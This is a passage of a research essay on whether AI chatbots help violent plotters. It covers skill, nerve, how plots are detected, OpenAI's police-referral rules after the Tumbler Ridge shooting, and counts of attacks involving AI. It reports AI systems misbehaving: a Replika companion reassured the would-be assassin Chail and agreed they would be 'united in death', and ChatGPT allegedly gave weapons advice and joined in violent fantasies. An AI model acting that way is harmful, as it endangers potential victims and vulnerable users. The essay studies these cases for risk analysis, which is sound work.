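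Bleek thinks any one of several obstacles would probably have stopped the biological programme. Suppose a group has to get past five obstacles and has a 20% chance with each. Its chance of getting past all five is about 1 in 3,000 (0.2⁵). Help that removed one obstacle would make success five times as likely, but the chance would still be only 1 in 625.

That is reassuring about a single attempt by a group like Aum, but less so about a group that keeps trying. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* concludes from the cult's failure that biological attacks may be much harder than many people have claimed. Danzig and colleagues, by contrast, regard a failed attempt as a warning that the same people may succeed later, because Aum's successes came after or alongside serious failures and repeated accidents did not deter it. Bleek agrees, and thinks the cult's troubles came about as much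 from its own bungling as from the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might not repeat them.

### Can a model pass on know-how?

Kenney reached his conclusions about the internet before chatbots could hold a conversation or look at photographs, and he was thinking mostly of fixed text, such as manuals. If GovAI's researchers are right to liken AI troubleshooting to online mentoring, a model could do part of what an experienced teacher does. Others would say that a model can only correct mistakes one at a time, so the user makes fewer failed attempts but gains no more of the underlying skill.

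Photographs and speech make the first view more plausible than text alone does, because a picture may show a mistake the beginner hasn't noticed. Someone learning to bake can send a photograph of a flat loaf and get a sensible diagnosis. But the photograph won't show how the dough felt, which the beginner has to learn by handling it. The answer probably depends on how much of a task's skill a camera or microphone can pick up.

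Evidence about terrorists learning online doesn't resolve the disagreement. In 2015 a senior police officer in Northern Ireland warned that dissident republicans were studying the bomb-making methods of the Taliban and the Islamic State, mainly on the internet. The political scientist Mumford reported the warning while writing about how terrorists learn. It seems to contradict Kenney, but militant republicans in Northern Ireland had decades of bombing experience, and people with that background can get more out of written material than beginners like the Khayat brothers can.

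The disagreement matters less for estimating harm than it first appears to, because a plotter would benefit from fewer failed attempts even if he gained no tacit knowledge. Suppose each practice attempt carries a 10% chance of discovery. Someone who needs ten attempts has a 35% chance of finishing practice undetected (0.9¹⁰). If a model's troubleshooting help cuts the number to four, the chance nearly doubles to 66%, even if he has learned nothing he could apply to another task.

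Once at the target, a plotter usually has one try, little time and nobody to consult, so he has to rely on what he has already learned. If he had fewer failed tries beforehand, he may have something that works but less practice in dealing with surprises.

An experiment with a harmless craft could distinguish between the two views. Researchers would divide beginners into three groups and give everyone the same number of practice attempts. One group would have a search engine, another a model that can see and hear, and the third an expert beside them. Everyone would then do a modified version of the task alone. Suppose 20% of the search-engine group and 70% of the expert's group succeeded. If the model's group scored close to 20%, the model would have taught little that lasted, even if its users got their first good result quickly. If the group scored close to 70%, the model would have passed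 on much of what an expert can teach.

The same experiment should record how many attempts each group needed while it still had help, because more attempts mean a plotter has to stay hidden for longer. Laboratory trials of novices using AI could include both measures. Neither can be obtained from reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has used chatbots for troubleshooting, because nobody knows how its members would have done without the chatbots.

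## Nerve and intent: plotters who stop, and attackers who do not seek the greatest harm

An experiment with a harmless craft can measure how well people learn, but not whether they would go through with violence. Nerve is the hardest of the four requirements to measure, because plotters who lose their nerve usually stop before anyone else knows about the plot.

Nerve is also easy to confuse with intent, which is what a person wants to bring about, including whether to kill, whom, and how many. A man who means to bomb a train but turns back at the station has the intent but not the nerve. A man who would readily beat up a stranger has nerve, but if he thinks bombing trains is shameful, he has no intent to bomb one. A good attack plan is no use to the second man, and it helps the first only if it also makes him more willing to go through with the attack.

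### Fear at close quarters

The sociologist Randall Collins (2009), in *Micro and Macro Causes of Violence*, argues that people are bad at violence because confronting another person frightens them. He drew on photographs, videos, interviews and first-hand observations of fights, and concluded that the main emotion in a violent confrontation is tension, which sometimes rises to paralysing fear. Most people do little or nothing. Those who do punch or shoot often miss, and soldiers and police officers are much less accurate in real confrontations than on a shooting range. Even alcohol seldom overcomes this tension and fear. Collins estimates that only 1% to 7% of drunken episodes in the United States and Britain lead to violence.

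Collins also cites a finding that 15–25% of front-line infantry in the Second World War did almost all the firing. The figure comes from the American military historian S. L. A. Marshall. Later historians have doubted whether he had the data to support it, but the rest of Collins's evidence doesn't depend on it.

If Collins is right, some of what looks like poor skill is fear. A person who shoots well in practice may miss at close quarters, and he could not have learned beforehand from a manual or tutor how he would react. The Sarajevo conspirators who let the archduke drive past seem to be an example, although one of them said he held back out of pity. The theory explains less about bombers, since Collins accepts that violence is easier for people who can avoid a confrontation. It also concerns the last moments before an attack, and many people stop long before then.

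### Why some extremists held back

*Recruitment and Radicalization among US Far-Right Terrorists* (Simi, Windisch and Sporer, 2016) examines what stops people earlier, using life-history interviews with 34 former white supremacists in the United States. Thirty of them had been violent extremists, but none had committed mass-casualty violence, such as a bombing or a shooting rampage. The study found four kinds of barrier, covering seven separate reasons, and 21 of the 34 people had met more than one kind. The last column of the table adds a judgement, which is not part of the study, about whether a ready-made plan would have made a difference.

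| Barrier | What held people back | People, of 34 | Would a ready-made plan weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Their group condemned mass violence | 6 | No |
| Preferences | They preferred to fight face to face | 11 | Unlikely |
| Focus and time | Drink and drugs | 12 | Possibly |
| Focus and time | Children, partners or work | 13 | Only if they lacked time |
| Disillusionment | Hypocrisy in the movement | 8 | No |
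| Disillusionment | Infighting | 15 | No |
| Moral apprehension | They could not justify killing people they saw as innocent | 18 | Unlikely |

Most of these reasons concern intent. Several of the street fighters thought that using a gun was unmanly. One man thought about assassinating President Bill Clinton but went no further, and said that by then his attention was on his children. Heavy drinking and drug use come closest to a planning problem, because Simi and colleagues think they disrupt the thinking that a large attack requires. One former skinhead said that methamphetamine had saved his life, because he stopped caring about anything else.

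A man the researchers call Keith got much further. He carried a bomb into a church, expecting to commit the largest attack of its kind in American history, and stopped when he saw the people inside. His nerve seems to have failed, but his intent may also have changed, since he said that his group died in his heart at that moment.

*Why Radicalization Fails* (Simi and Windisch, 2018), the published version of the study, regroups the barriers into five, which still include moral apprehension. *On the permissibility of homicidal violence* (Windisch, Simi and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar finding from interviews with 91 former white supremacists in North America. The interviewees considered killing largely wrong and politically useless, though they could also see it as justified in a racial holy war or by a command from God.

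All of these people had left the movement, and people looking back may prefer to remember scruples rather than laziness or fear. The 2016 study also had no comparison group of people who carried out a mass attack, so it can't show that the barriers prevented attacks. Some attackers go ahead despite the same barriers; Simi and colleagues point out that parenthood did not stop the couple who attacked San Bernardino. The researchers looked only for obstacles inside the movement and in people's own lives, so the fact that their list omits a lack of planning knowledge is not evidence that it didn't matter.

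### The shoe bomber who stayed at home

Saajid Badat's withdrawal from the shoe-bomb plot of December 2001 shows the effect of nerve unusually clearly, because he and Richard Reid had the same plan and similar devices. The Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda training* (2014) reports Badat's testimony to a New York court about his part in the plot. He had trained with al-Qaeda in Afghanistan for about three years when one of its leaders asked whether he would blow up an American airliner, and he agreed. Osama bin Laden then met him and told him to recite a verse of the Koran if he became nervous, so al-Qaeda evidently thought he might lose his nerve.

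Badat returned to Britain with a bomb and visited his parents in Gloucester. They knew nothing of the plot, but his father told him, "You better not be one of those sleepers," and his mother also made her disapproval clear. Badat said he decided then to back out. He took the bomb apart and sent word to Reid that he would be on his own. Reid went ahead, and passengers and crew overpowered him on the plane.

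Reports differ on how close Badat came to carrying out the attack. According to The Irish Times' *'Shoebomber' accomplice jailed for 13 years*, he had a ticket to fly from Manchester to Amsterdam on 17 December and then on to the United States, and changed his mind with three days to go. Prosecutors told the court that he never bought a ticket for the American flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Co-Plotter of ‘Shoe Bomber’ Gets 13 Years*. Either way, he already had the target, the training and the weapon, and nobody had detected him, so a better plan would have added nothing.

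He kept his intent after he lost his nerve. He held on to the explosives for two years, and when a lawyer asked him about it in 2014 he said, "I hadn't really switched my views." *Briton admits to flying plane over UK 'with explosives in my shoe'* (Neumeister, 2014) reported that he thought he might need the explosives again. This is hard to reconcile with his sentencing in 2005, when the judge credited him with "a genuine change of heart" and gave him 13 years. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that he would otherwise have faced 50. By 2012 he had given a court less noble reasons for stopping, which Dawn listed as reluctance, fear and the effect on his family. The later accounts are more believable because they are less flattering, although he gave them as a cooperating witness whose help had already shortened his sentence.

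### Do terrorists want to kill as many people as they can?

Badat wanted to kill a planeload of people and could not go through with it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Terrorism Is Not Effective* that killing is not the main aim of most terrorists. Terrorist groups often have money, time and willing members, yet most attacks kill hardly anybody. In a database of more than 19,000 attacks between 1968 and 2004, only about 35% injured anyone. Individuals with no organisation behind them have sometimes killed more people than well-funded groups. A group that cared above all about the death toll would change its methods, but terrorist groups have kept the same ones for generations. Branwen concludes that they must be getting something else out of terrorism, and suggests it is companionship and excitement, because elaborate plots are fun to discuss with friends and a deadlier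 approach would be duller.

The argument relies on inferring what people want from what they do. But a man who always buys expensive coffee may still be trying to save money if he doesn't know about the cheaper coffee or can't get to the shop that sells it.

Incompetence is an obvious rival explanation for the low toll. Branwen answers that stupidity might account for one group's failure, but not for the failure of nearly all groups over such a long time. However, other causes could affect nearly all of them. Every clandestine group has to hide, which Kenney found limits practice, and if Collins is right, almost everybody is bad at violence. Aum Shinrikyo and many other plotters plainly wanted mass casualties and fell short.

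Habit could also keep the toll low. CSIS found that most groups stick to familiar methods, and such a group might never look for another method even if it wanted to kill many people.

Political limits on violence also support Branwen's conclusion. One former white supremacist told Simi and colleagues that violence would bring trouble with federal agents and put off the ordinary white people his group hoped to recruit. Another said his group threatened to hurt any member whose violence gave it a bad name. These groups held back out of calculation, and fun had little to do with it. But only six of the 34 interviewees had joined such groups. Most had joined groups that endorsed mass-casualty violence, and they didn't commit any either.

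These explanations imply different responses if someone gives a group a deadlier plan. If its members joined for companionship, they will probably ignore the plan. If habit or ignorance has held them back, they may use it. A group that limits its violence for political reasons would reject the plan, or might use the advice to keep casualties down. The low toll of past attacks is consistent with all of these explanations, so we can't use it to determine which one applies to a particular group.

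Branwen's argument best explains the typical terrorist and some lone attackers, such as Arthur Bremer, who wanted attention more than any particular politician's death. It is much less reassuring about total harm, because a few groups that do want mass killing can cause a large share of the deaths. Even if Branwen is right about nine groups in ten, the danger from better planning depends mainly on the groups that want mass killing.

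### Can a chatbot supply resolve?

On Christmas morning 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, surrendered to a police officer in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", an AI companion he had created on the app Replika, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. According to Gizmodo, prosecutors claimed that he had not decided to act until he shared his thoughts with the chatbot.

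In the judge's chronology, however, Chail had chosen his target and bought his weapon before he first wrote to the chatbot. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, accepted that Chail conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar in 1919. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

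Its replies were inconsistent. On 5 December he told it he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 11 December, when he wrote that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On 13 December he asked whether he was mad or delusional, and it replied that it did not think so. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

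Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought this might have strengthened his resolve. One, who was treating Chail, considered him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given. The other, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Chail said the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motivation. Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by December and believed he was communicating with an angel through the app, but that he had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years, to begin in a secure hospital.

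The chatbot may also have helped to stop him. At 8.06 that morning Chail sent about thirty people a video announcing the assassination, and four minutes later he gave himself up. He told the police in February 2022 that he had remembered the chatbot's message that his purpose was to live, and had realised that he was not a killer. Hilliard accepted that this memory was why Chail abandoned the plan, although a defendant has an interest in saying that he changed his mind, and the officer had already spotted Chail and begun to approach.

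In this case the chatbot supplied very little planning knowledge. If it affected the outcome, it did so through its effect on his nerve, first by making death attractive and then by giving him a reason to live.

### Encouragement and interruption

A model that writes attack plans could also affect nerve by making the act feel achievable. Someone who daydreams about an attack can put it off indefinitely while he has no idea how to begin, and a finished plan removes that excuse. But Collins thinks that people who carry out rampage killings build up much of their motivation while they prepare in secret, because they enjoy having an exciting hidden life. Getting a complete plan in one evening might shorten that period and leave the user less committed. If he worked on the plan with a chatbot for weeks, the conversations could become part of the hidden life and strengthen his motivation.

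A refusal or a challenge could interrupt the process. Badat's father did not know about the bomb, yet a single remark from him outweighed years of training and bin Laden's personal encouragement. The message that Chail remembered was also a challenge, though a gentle one. A bare refusal to help gives a plotter less to think about than either of these, but it might still make him pause. A chatbot could also displace the people who would have challenged him. Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai.

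Even a small effect on plotters' nerve could change the number of attacks. In the earlier example of 100 plotters, 50 gave up and ten of the remaining 50 completed an attack. If chatbots persuaded five of those who gave up to carry on, and they succeeded at the same one-in-five rate, there would be one more attack, and there would be one fewer if chatbots persuaded five of the other 50 to give up.

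One case cannot show which effect is more common, and Replika's model in 2021 was far weaker than current ones. Researchers can send models scripted messages from an imaginary person with violent plans, but this shows only how the models respond, not what a real person would do next. They could also recruit people who are angry with somebody and randomly assign them to an agreeable chatbot, one that challenges them, or none, then compare how much each group still wants to retaliate. That would measure a change in real people, though hardly any of them would be as isolated or determined as Chail.

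## Detection: how plots are discovered

If Chail had confided in a person instead of a chatbot, that person might have talked him out of the attack or called the police. Such calls expose many plots. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) traces how the authorities first learned of terrorist plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009.

### The first clue

The study draws on public records of 86 plots to kill people or do catastrophic damage to infrastructure. Eighteen reached execution, and the other 68 ended earlier because somebody intervened. For each of those, the researchers recorded who supplied the first clue.

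| Who supplied the first clue | Foiled plots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law enforcement | 20 | 29% |
| State or local police | 15 | 22% |
| Members of the public | 20 | 29% |
| Intelligence work | 13 | 19% |

The public's share includes only people who came forward by themselves. Informants who were already working for the police count as law enforcement.

The most common first clue, in 29 of the 68 cases, was a report of a specific plot. In 12 of these, a member of the public learned of the plot and told the authorities. In another 12, the plotter asked for help from someone who turned out to be an informant or an undercover officer. Ordinary policing exposed 12 more plots, six through investigations of robberies, thefts or similar crimes linked to the preparations, and six through unrelated police work such as traffic stops. Reports of suspicious behaviour led to another 10. The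 remaining 17 were discovered through links with known suspects or through earlier, non-violent attacks.

Piecing together separate investigations or intelligence records triggered a full investigation in only three of the 68 cases. Dahl similarly found, in a larger collection of cases, that the authorities usually stop a plot because they get precise information about it, most often through domestic police and security work. Both studies probably understate the role of intelligence agencies, whose successes often stay secret.

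People seldom stop a terrorist plot during the attack itself. *30 Terrorist Plots Foiled* (Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill, 2010) lists 30 plots against the United States that failed after September 2001. Law enforcement prevented 28 of them, and passengers and crew stopped the other two by overpowering Reid and Abdulmutallab on their planes. The 2007 study that Schneier summarises also found that what happens before an attack most influences whether it succeeds. Attacks on protected politicians are different because bodyguards can intervene at the last moment, as they did with Fromme and Routh.

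A clue is useful only if somebody acts on it. Strom and colleagues found that the authorities had some warning of seven of the 18 executed plots. In three, the attacker was already under investigation or court supervision. In the other four, officials did not fully pursue the clue or did not pass it on. Abdulmutallab's father, for example, had told American officials he was worried about his son's extremist views and possible travel to Yemen. They opened a file, but it did not contain enough specific information to put the son on the main screening list.

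### Why elaborate plots come to light

Elaborate plots last longer and involve more steps that someone might notice. One analysis of planned terrorist incidents counted the preparatory activities in each. Six or more appeared in 15% of the least sophisticated incidents and in 56% of the most sophisticated. Incidents planned by more people also tended to involve more preparation. Among those planned by one person, 54% involved two or fewer preparatory activities, while 52% of those planned by four or more people involved at least six. The chance of failure rose with the sophistication of the plan, the amount of preparation and the length of the planning.

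This pattern may arise because more preparation exposes plotters to more people, or because complicated plans have more parts that can break. Failure rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations. A six-step plot will fail 47% of the time whether each step has a 10% chance of being discovered or a 10% chance of going wrong, but good advice would help plotters far more in the second case.

Data from Jensen and colleagues suggest that mass-casualty plots, those meant to kill or injure at least four people, fail more often both because they are more exposed to discovery and because they are harder to carry out. They were less likely than other plots to reach the use of a weapon. Most plots in the full dataset that ended before that point were foiled, so exposure probably accounts for much of the difference. Mass-casualty plots also failed more often after someone had used a weapon. About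 a third of those that got that far reached four casualties, while about 70% of all plots that did so achieved their immediate goal.

The way researchers learn about plots may exaggerate the link between preparation and detection. A foiled plot usually leads to a prosecution, which documents the preparations in detail, whereas a simple attack whose perpetrator dies may leave few records. When police let a plot continue while they gather evidence, they also make it longer, so some of the recorded preparation would be a result of detection.

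Detection depends heavily on the kind of attack. Strom and colleagues found more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental activists but left them out of their 86 plots. The authorities had foiled none of these attacks in advance, so including them would cut the foiled share from 79% to 31% at most. Such attacks probably took less preparation than a mass-casualty plot, but the police also gave them lower priority.

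If exposure causes many of the failures, a model that encourages a plotter to try something more ambitious could make him less likely to complete an attack, because the extra preparation would expose him more. It could still increase expected harm if the attacks that succeeded killed many more people.

### Lone actors and the people around them

Someone who acts alone has no accomplices who might inform on him, attract surveillance or confess. Strom and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the 35 plots by one person were carried out, compared with 16% of the 51 by groups. With so few plots, a gap that size could easily be due to chance, but it fits the European finding that jihadists acting alone went undetected about twice as often as groups.

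Yet many lone actors tell someone what they intend to do. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe. Other people knew about the person's grievance in 82% of cases and about his commitment to an extremist ideology in 79%. In 64%, he had told family or friends that he intended to take part in terrorism. The Secret Service found such disclosures about as common among people who attacked or approached public figures.

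These figures may overstate how common leakage is among all lone plotters. The 119 include people whom the police caught before they could attack, some of them perhaps because they had talked. Much of the information also comes from news reports, and acquaintances may see a warning in an old remark only after an attack. But the figures may also miss some leakage, because a confidant who did nothing has a good reason to keep quiet afterwards.

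The study also has no comparison group of people who said similar things and never attacked anyone. A friend who hears a threat has to decide whether it is serious, and most angry remarks are not. Friends may also feel loyal, or fear what the police will do. So even if two thirds of lone plotters talk, their friends and families could not necessarily have stopped two thirds of the attacks.

### A confidant that is not a person

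A chatbot could take the place of some of these people. In 12 of the 68 foiled plots, the first clue came when the plotter approached an informant or undercover officer, and in another three it came from an attempt to find partners or a group online. If a model had met all of those plotters' needs, investigators would have missed the first clue in 22% of the foiled plots. This is why GovAI warns that AI could make plots harder to detect. But 22% is an upper limit, because many of these plotters wanted weapons or accomplices, which a chatbot could not give them. Other clues might also have exposed them later.

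Plotters could also confide in a chatbot instead of a friend or relative who has no part in the plot. Suppose that 64 of every 100 lone plotters would tell family or friends, as in the study by Gill and colleagues, and that someone they told would call the police in one in four of those cases. That exposes 16 plots. If half of the 64 told a chatbot instead, relatives and friends would expose only eight. Now suppose that 20 of the 36 who would have told nobody also talked to a chatbot. The company would then have conversations with 52 plotters, and it would need to expose eight of them, or about 15%, to make up for the plots that friends and relatives no longer reported.

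Apart from the 64%, nobody has measured these rates, but the comparison depends on how often people switch from human confidants to chatbots and how often companies recognise a real plot. A relative knows the person and hears few threats, while a company sees a huge number of conversations with strangers and cannot easily tell whether they mean what they write.

OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that automated systems flag worrying conversations, which trained staff then read in context. Staff can dismiss the alert, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police. This process depends on having enough reviewers, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material.

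A review of this kind led to an arrest in Florida. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the local police (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said that he owned none. The conversation was good evidence that he was thinking about murder, but much poorer evidence of whether he could carry it out.

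### Chats as evidence

Even when nobody reads a conversation in time, it may help investigators afterwards. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows the company to give user data to governments only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. According to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, OpenAI received 75 requests for content, such as conversations, in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62. Content requests rose to 146 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Emergency requests rose from ten to 28. The totals do not show how many requests concerned violence.

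Chat logs could also help to explain why attacks fail. Researchers have usually had to reconstruct a plotter's thinking years later from trials, diaries and interviews. A log records what he asked at the time, and could show whether he was missing information, struggling with a practical task or having doubts. Researchers would need the model's replies as well as the user's messages to work this out, and investigators may not always get both. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian case in which the defence lawyer argued that OpenAI had handed over only the accused man's side of the conversation.

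### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) reports that five of the dead were pupils. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

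OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June, and staff reviewed it and banned her. The company told 1130 NewsRadio, a Vancouver station, that it had also considered notifying the police but decided against it because the activity did not seem to indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says that the conversations described violent scenarios and that employees discussed whether to alert the authorities. Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025* adds that some employees urged the company to escalate the case. It also reports that British Columbia officials, who met OpenAI the day after the shooting, complained that the company did not mention the banned account. The day after the meeting, OpenAI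 asked them to put it in touch with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy disclosed in a 26 February letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that Van Rootselaar had used a second account (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. A ban without a referral may therefore achieve little. It interrupts the help a user is getting, but it doesn't alert anyone who could speak to them, and the company may lose track of them.

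It is still unclear how alarming the conversations were. In September the magazine Mother Jones published what it said was an account of them, without disclosing its sources. In November *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described another media report, alleging that ChatGPT gave practical advice about weapons and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If these reports are accurate, some of the exchanges may have been on the second account, which OpenAI's reviewers had not seen when they made their decision in June.

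### Would a call have prevented the shooting?

British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

A call from OpenAI would have prevented the attack only if the police had taken it seriously, found legal grounds to act, and kept Van Rootselaar from attacking for the next eight months. Police had questioned Arthur Bremer two days before he shot George Wallace, and three of the attackers in Strom and colleagues' study were already under investigation or supervision. But public tips were the first clue in 20 of the 68 plots that the study counts as foiled. A call would have given the police a chance to prevent the attack that they did not otherwise get from OpenAI, but nobody can say how likely they were to succeed.

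Someone other than OpenAI may also have been able to give a warning. *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026) reports that in October the authorities charged a 30-year-old from Washington State with conspiracy in connection with the shooting. The suspect has not been convicted. If the charge is correct, Van Rootselaar was not a lone actor in the usual sense, and at least one other person knew something of what she intended.

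### How the rules on contacting police changed

The word "imminent" explains much of OpenAI's decision in June 2025. According to Gizmodo, the company said later that year that its reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. But attackers often prepare for months, so a strict test of imminence will miss many plotters early on, when there is the most time to stop them.

O'Leary's letter set out looser criteria for referring cases. A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess difficult cases. Under the new protocol, she wrote, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

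According to the letter, OpenAI began these changes "several months ago", which seems to mean before the shooting. If the looser criteria were in force by then, reviewing old bans again might have brought Van Rootselaar's account to the attention of the police. In March, Solomon similarly asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

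Canada's government pressured OpenAI in other ways too. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the justice minister threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly. meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reports that the country's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols by 10 April. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, argues that restricting who can use chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour.

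OpenAI's policy of April 2026 keeps the phrase "imminent and credible" along with the more flexible criteria. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that the company announced further changes at the end of October. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations. Other companies have disclosed less. A consultant's blog post, Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), says that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so.

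### Warnings and false alarms

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests, how many concerned specific people, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

One of the two news stories that OpenAI linked to as support covers the Brazilian case. Police there arrested a 36-year-old farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, and his lawyer denies his guilt. Those dates put his arrest in June, so OpenAI must have made that referral before the quarter began. The outcome so far doesn't show whether police prevented a murder or jailed a man for words he would never have acted on.

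A company that lowers its threshold for reporting users to the police will catch more real plots but also report more harmless people. Suppose a system flags a million users, 20 of whom will attack someone. If reviewers recognise 16 of the 20 and wrongly report one in 1,000 of the others, the police receive 16 real warnings and about 1,000 false ones. With a lower threshold, reviewers might recognise 19 of the 20 but wrongly report one in 100 of the others, which would give the police about 10,000 false warnings. Catching the three extra plots would require about 9,000 more investigations of people who were never going to attack.

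More false warnings could also weaken the response to real ones. Police have limited time, and in four of the cases Strom and colleagues examined, officials had a clue but did not fully follow it up. People who fear a visit from the police may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some who might have sought help after a calm reply.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, beginning in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing particular figures. It would be especially useful to know the share of referrals in which the police found signs of real preparation, and the number of people who went on to attack after OpenAI had flagged their accounts and decided not to report them.

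## What attackers have gained from chatbots so far

OpenAI's reports to the police identify users who talked to ChatGPT about violence, but they aren't evidence that the chatbot would have helped those users commit it. Better evidence comes from people who planned or carried out attacks. In 2026 several researchers published collections of such cases, and the terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich published interviews with former members of Boko Haram.

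### Counting the cases

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, looked for plots in Europe and North America in which generative AI had an operational role. It excluded the many sympathisers who use AI only to make or spread propaganda. Its October 2026 paper, *Tell me how to make a bomb*, counts at least eleven such plots since the start of 2025 but analyses twelve.

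Either number is small compared with the 119 attacks and plots that Europol and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue together recorded in the EU and the United States in 2025 alone. Their definitions differ from ICCT's, but fewer than one plot in ten seems to have involved known AI use. The true share is probably higher, because police often don't disclose what they find on a suspect's phone. In August 2026, for example, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. They alleged that he had used AI in the potential planning, but did not say what he had used it for.

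Tech Against Terrorism's tracker contains more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", according to a summary from Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime prevention congress. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and attacks that killed more than 70 people. The tracker includes cases from any region and covers mass violence as well as terrorism, so a school shooting with no political motive can qualify.

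The 70 deaths include everyone killed in attacks by people who had used AI, whether or not AI contributed. A few attacks probably account for most of the deaths. If the tracker includes the New Orleans vehicle attack of January 2025, the New Delhi explosion of November 2025 and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, those three account for roughly half.

The cases also differ greatly in what the AI did. The Middle East Media Research Institute lists the New Orleans attack as an AI case because the attacker had AI-enabled smart glasses, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* describes how he used them to look over the area in advance. An ordinary camera could have recorded the same streets. In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help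 before he stabbed classmates, according to the German broadcaster DW. Writing it may have affected his resolve, but a manifesto doesn't help someone carry out a stabbing. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell in New Delhi aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making.

| Case | What the AI did | What else the attacker had | How it ended |
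|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, January 2025 | Came built into glasses used for reconnaissance | A truck, guns and past army service | 14 people killed |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Answered questions about explosives, guns and supplies | A long special forces career | Seven people slightly hurt, attacker dead |
| Vienna, April 2025 | Exchanged violent fantasies and received questions about explosives | Nothing known | Arrest, with no imminent plot |
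| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Served as a research tool on explosives | A partner, materials and time to practise | Four people hurt, attacker dead |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | Helped with a manifesto | A knife | Three pupils wounded |
| New Delhi, November 2025 | Served as a research tool on explosives | An organised cell | At least a dozen people killed |

A third collection, by Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber, sorts the operational uses of AI in 2025 into three kinds. According to the excerpt republished in Small Wars Journal (2025), plotters used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and security, to create images of a planned attack, and to refine their tactics in conversation. Only the last of these is much like having an adviser. Plotters could already learn about such subjects from manuals and search engines, and an image of the attack may excite a plotter more than it helps him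 plan.

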